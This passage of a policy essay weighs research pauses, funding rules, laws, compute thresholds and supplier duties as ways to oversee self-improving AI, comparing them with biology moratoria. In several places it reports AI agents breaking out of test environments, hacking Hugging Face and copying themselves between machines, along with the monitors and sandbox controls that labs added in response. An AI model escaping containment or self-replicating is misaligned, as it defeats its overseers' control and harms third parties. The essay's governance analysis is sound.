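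He has a point about alignment experiments, but people could have used the time for other work. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, wrote in 2026 that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development. People could have started building those tools in 2023 with the models they had.

The pauses of summer 2026 were shorter and more practical. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the run if they don't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment,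 and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

These pauses did well on two of the three measures, since some training stopped and the companies strengthened their controls. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and the new controls bind nobody else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

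*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced a further delay on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which gives the main purpose as better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

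By contrast, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate from their model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic didn't stop its R&D. Researchers can keep improving algorithms with existing models, and the next training run benefits from those improvements.

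Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things, so both could be right. A six-week delay may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. The forecast also leaves out the delay's stated purpose. If Anthropic used the time to make its weights much harder to steal, that could matter more than three days, but outsiders can't yet judge whether it did.

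The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced at the same time could have a larger effect. If a company kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland expects the wait to delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the corresponding delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

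In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting causes two to three days of delay, because the wait applies again to every new model. The delay is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, six more generations of models before the critical point. If all progress stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, more than double the 37 in the simulation. Both figures are far short of the year or two that Amodei says would make a real difference.

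### What the successful pauses had in common

The pauses of 1974 and 2012 were the most effective at stopping research. Both involved few laboratories, whose leaders mostly knew one another and could tell who was doing what. Many of those laboratories also depended on NIH funding, so a scientist who ignored the pause could lose funding as well as colleagues' approval. The 1974 pause also had a well-defined task, which was to hold a meeting and work out how to contain the experiments. In 2012 the task was vaguer, and the pause lasted six times as long as planned.

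A moratorium needs more than a common funder, though. In the 2025 suspensions, the common funder stopped the projects it chose, but it chose them badly and had no replacement rules ready.

AI research partly meets the first condition. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their senior staff know one another well enough to sign the same statement. But experiments with self-modifying agents cost much less than training those models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $22,000. A pause among a few companies would not cover most of the people who could run such experiments.

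AI research has no common funder. Companies pay for their own, and two of the largest are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg wrote that scientists at publicly funded institutions need to act early, and that it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. By that standard, the chance for an Asilomar in AI has probably passed.

The law could give the government some of the power a funder has over research. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the commercial release, training or internal use of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects many disputes over how to use the power. A government with this power could order companies within its reach to halt, without relying on their goodwill.

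Some AI pauses have a defined task, as Anthropic's delay did. Lifland would keep existentially dangerous AI from being built until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, which he expects to take many years. That may be the right goal, but there is no agreed way to tell when it has been met, and a halt without a clear end is harder to start. The scientists of 1974 only had to agree on containment before they could resume, without settling whether recombinant DNA was safe. An AI halt could have a similarly limited task, such as building the verification tools that the employees asked for and setting up a body to review experiments.

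The 1974 pause was also narrow. Berg's group asked scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment, and nearly all other work in molecular biology continued. A comparable halt in AI might cover runs in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, and experiments that let a system copy itself to machines outside the laboratory. Companies would give up little by agreeing to this now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also says it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors with no human intervention or understanding. A halt this narrow would not satisfy Lifland or Häggström, because companies could continue the partly automated research that is already speeding them up.

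## Whom the rules would reach

Even a narrow halt needs a way to make people comply. In American biology, that is mostly the threat of losing federal money. The July 2026 policy doesn't make dangerous gain-of-function research illegal, and the U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work by American organisations would take further action by Congress.

### The private funding gap in biology

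How far the policy applies to a privately funded project depends on where the work happens. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though refusing could count against it if it later seeks federal funding or contracts. A university that takes federal life-science money must look for dangerous projects funded by others and report them to its main federal funder every year, but it doesn't have to stop them. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, the lawyer Baer (2026) counts this institution-wide reach among the policy's most consequential features.

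Some biological rules apply regardless of who funds the research. The Federal Select Agent Program is required by statute and covers any laboratory that holds a listed pathogen. The gap in oversight is therefore widest for dangerous work on unlisted organisms.

President Trump's order of May 2025 was meant to extend oversight to dangerous research done without federal funding. According to PolicyRisk (2025), it gave the White House science office 180 days to develop and implement a strategy to govern, limit and track that research. The deadline fell in early November 2025. The policy of July 2026 leaves the question to an interagency working group, which will explore the options.

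The rules for synthetic DNA have the same gap. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check the orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to voluntary efforts in the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a much stronger policy. Recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters. But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut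 competitors who do.

Congress has two screening bills before it but has passed neither. U.S. Congress' *S. 3741* (2026), a bipartisan Senate bill, went to committee in January. It would make screening compulsory, with civil penalties of up to $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill on the same subject that was introduced on 31 August and sent to committee. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

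Congress has been slow to pass the law even though the industry mostly wants it. Major American DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. So have the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who were among 69 signatories of an open letter described in the newsletter of NSCEB (2026), a national commission on biotechnology. If Congress takes this long over a measure that the regulated companies support, a law on self-improving AI could take even longer.

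### Why a funding rule would do less for AI

An AI version of the July policy would apply to university researchers with federal grants but would hardly affect the leading AI companies, which pay for their own research. It might do some harm by restricting academics who study how self-modifying systems fail, while leaving the fastest-moving work unrestricted.

The government has some influence over AI companies as a customer. It could copy the part of the biology policy that covers whole institutions and make review of a company's internal experiments a condition of federal contracts, even for experiments unrelated to the contract. This would fit well with the outside audits that six companies accepted under the White House accord. But a company can give up a contract to avoid review, and it probably will if the contract earns it $200 million a year and a delayed model would cost it $1 billion.

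### Laws, licences and lawsuits

A law can apply to everyone in a country, whoever funds them. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. According to a legal analysis on Huxiu, SB 53 also counts the computing used to retrain a model towards that model's total, and developing a model can trigger regulation under an Illinois act. But the main disclosure duties start when a company deploys a model, so the state laws influence training mostly indirectly, through risk assessments and annual outside audits.

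A licensing requirement goes further, because it makes starting without permission illegal. Licensing suits a field with a few large, visible developers. It is much harder to enforce against thousands of people with rented computers, since officials would first have to discover the experiments.

The main attraction of lawsuits is that they don't require anyone to define dangerous research in advance. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a non-profit that has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. According to Huxiu, Hugging Face has not publicly tried to hold OpenAI responsible and has instead worked with it to repair the damage. Liability may therefore depend on whether the victim wants to sue.

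Liability also gives small developers too little reason to be careful. Suppose a start-up with $10 million in assets plans an experiment with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10,000. Compulsory insurance would help if any insurer were willing to cover such a risk.

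Journals and conferences can set conditions too. The July policy suggests that editors consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous pathogen work. That matters to academics, whose careers depend on publishing, but AI researchers often post their code and results online without waiting for a journal.

### Would a computing threshold catch this research?

Many proposals for regulating AI apply only above a certain amount of training computation. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A threshold like this is easy to apply and exempts nearly everyone except large companies, but that exemption is a weakness when the aim is to oversee self-improvement research.

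Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then working independently, published a good test case called *autoresearch* in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). In it, an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well it predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the edit if the result improves, discards it otherwise, and starts again. Karpathy wrote the instructions and kept the scoring code off limits to the agent.

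Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. Bouchard, in *Your AI Can Improve Itself*, adds that all this happened on a single graphics processor. Karpathy's documentation also describes a one-processor set-up, but at its stated pace of about 12 experiments an hour, the agent would have run about 576 in two days, not 700. Perhaps many runs crashed early, or Karpathy used more hardware.

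Either way, the experiment was tiny. The processor on which Karpathy tested the code, Nvidia's H100, performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the number format usual for training. A five-minute run therefore uses at most $3\times10^{17}$ operations, and

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3\times10^{17}}\approx 33\text{ million}.$$

The EU threshold is at least 33 million times the compute used to train each autoresearch model. A single H100 would need more than 300 years to reach it. A threshold low enough to cover autoresearch would also cover almost any student who trains a language model for a class.

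Autoresearch counts as small-scale AI R&D automation because its agent improves another model rather than itself. A threshold based on training compute fits the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies itself, even less well because it uses no training compute.

Regulators could also count the computation used to run models. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce a token, so one with 100 billion active parameters would reach $10^{25}$ operations after about 50 trillion tokens. The 10,000 agents in Lermen's example would produce that many tokens in about two months, so this rule could cover a company that automates its research on a large scale. But if tokens cost $3 per million, the $22,000 spent on the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run would buy only about 7 billion, nearly 7,000 times too few to reach $10^{25}$ operations.

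Most small experiments probably don't need review, and autoresearch is one that doesn't. But a small experiment can still be dangerous. The Qwen model that copied itself between machines in tests by Air and colleagues runs on one data-centre chip. Computing thresholds are therefore a poor way to find dangerous experiments, though they are a reasonable way to find companies whose overall research needs oversight.

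### Reaching small experiments through suppliers

Rules could also reach small laboratories through the companies that supply them, as DNA screening does. In AI, these suppliers sell access to models or rent out chips. A model provider could ask for evidence of an outside review before allowing a run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Such runs would be harder to recognise than a smallpox gene, because a self-modifying agent's requests look much like ordinary programming. Providers would have to rely partly on what customers told them.

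Suppliers can't control people who have their own equipment. Some laboratories own benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA on site. Under the November policy, these machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A downloaded AI model can't be locked in the same way, because anyone with the weights can run them with different software. Someone with an open-weight model and a suitable chip could do the whole experiment without a supplier noticing.

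### Research under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies regardless of who funds a developer, but it is mainly a law about products. Apollo Research quotes Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. On this reading, experiments, pretraining and later training all fall outside the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, not for an agent that gets out by accident.

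Apollo Research thinks the exemption covers only the time before any deployment, including deployment inside the company, although it sees some uncertainty for general-purpose models. This matters for AI R&D automation because using a model to build the next one might count as deployment, in which case the Act might cover that work even if the public never gets access to the model. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) likewise warns researchers that the exceptions may not protect them.

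The testing incidents of 2026 have made this a practical dispute. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU's AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

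The comparison fits the accident but not the law, because biosafety rules apply before a virus escapes. On the official's interpretation, two companies could run the same reckless experiment, and only the one whose agent happened to affect Europe would have to answer for it. That would work like liability, except that the Commission would pursue the company instead of the victim doing so.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a legal theory closer to advance review, under which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company would then have to consider an experiment's dangers before running it, even if nothing went wrong. But the duty to assess risks falls on companies that place models on the EU market, so a laboratory that never releases anything could still be outside the Act.

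Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's annual sales.

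### Would the work move abroad?

Chinese researchers are openly working towards self-improving AI. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a September roadmap by 35 of them, including some at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The roadmap has five levels, ranging from AI that carries out upgrades people designed to AI that can redesign the improvement process itself. The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels, with about three quarters in the lowest two and about 29 papers (5.9 percent) in the highest.

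The roadmap treats recursive self-improvement as a goal, but even at its fifth level, people could set the objectives, protect the tests and veto releases. The roadmap also isn't government policy. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry has rejected AI warnings aimed at China while calling for cooperation on global governance. In November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Depending on the final text, those standards could cover research before release, which would make them broader than the EU Act as Scannell reads it.

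American limits could backfire if they moved research to places with weaker safeguards. Suppose a fraction $d$ of the restricted work continues abroad, where it is $r$ times as risky as it was at home. The total risk falls only if

$$dr<1.$$

If 30 percent of the work moves abroad and is twice as risky there, total risk falls by 40 percent, assuming the rules eliminate the risk from the rest. If half of it moves and is three times as risky, total risk rises by 50 percent. Nobody has good estimates for AI of how much work would move or how much riskier it would become. Frontier research would be slow to move because it needs huge data centres and specialised staff. Small experiments don't need to move, since anyone abroad can download the code.

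Biology offers only partial guidance on research abroad. The July policy bars federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, and for research elsewhere abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. Other foreign research that could pose a threat can get funding only if an agency finds local oversight adequate. The United States can therefore stop paying for risky work abroad, but laboratories with other funding can continue it. In 2025 Richard Ebright told Britschgi that restricting only research in China and similar countries would be a "tragic error", because the same experiment is just as dangerous in the United States. An escaped AI system would likewise be about as dangerous wherever it started, which is a reason for international rules as well as domestic ones.

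The United States doesn't fund China's AI companies, so it has no grants to withdraw. It can restrict exports of chips and access to American models, which could slow the training of large models. But these restrictions would do little to limit small experiments, because Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen are already good enough for them.

Each lever reaches a different set of people:

| Lever | Leading AI companies | University researchers | Small firms and individuals | Developers abroad |
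|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on research grants | Hardly | Yes | Rarely | Only if they take the money |
| Conditions on government contracts | Yes, if they want the contracts | Some | Rarely | Rarely |
| National law or licensing | Yes | Yes | In theory, but hard to enforce | Mainly if they sell in the country |
| Training-compute thresholds | Yes | Rarely | Almost never | Mainly if they sell in the country |
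| Duties on model and chip suppliers | Partly, since many run their own models | Yes, unless they use their own equipment | Yes, unless they use their own equipment | Only if they use covered suppliers |
| Liability | Yes, after harm | Yes, after harm | Weakly, as they can't pay for a disaster | Weakly |
| Publishers' conditions | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Mostly academics |
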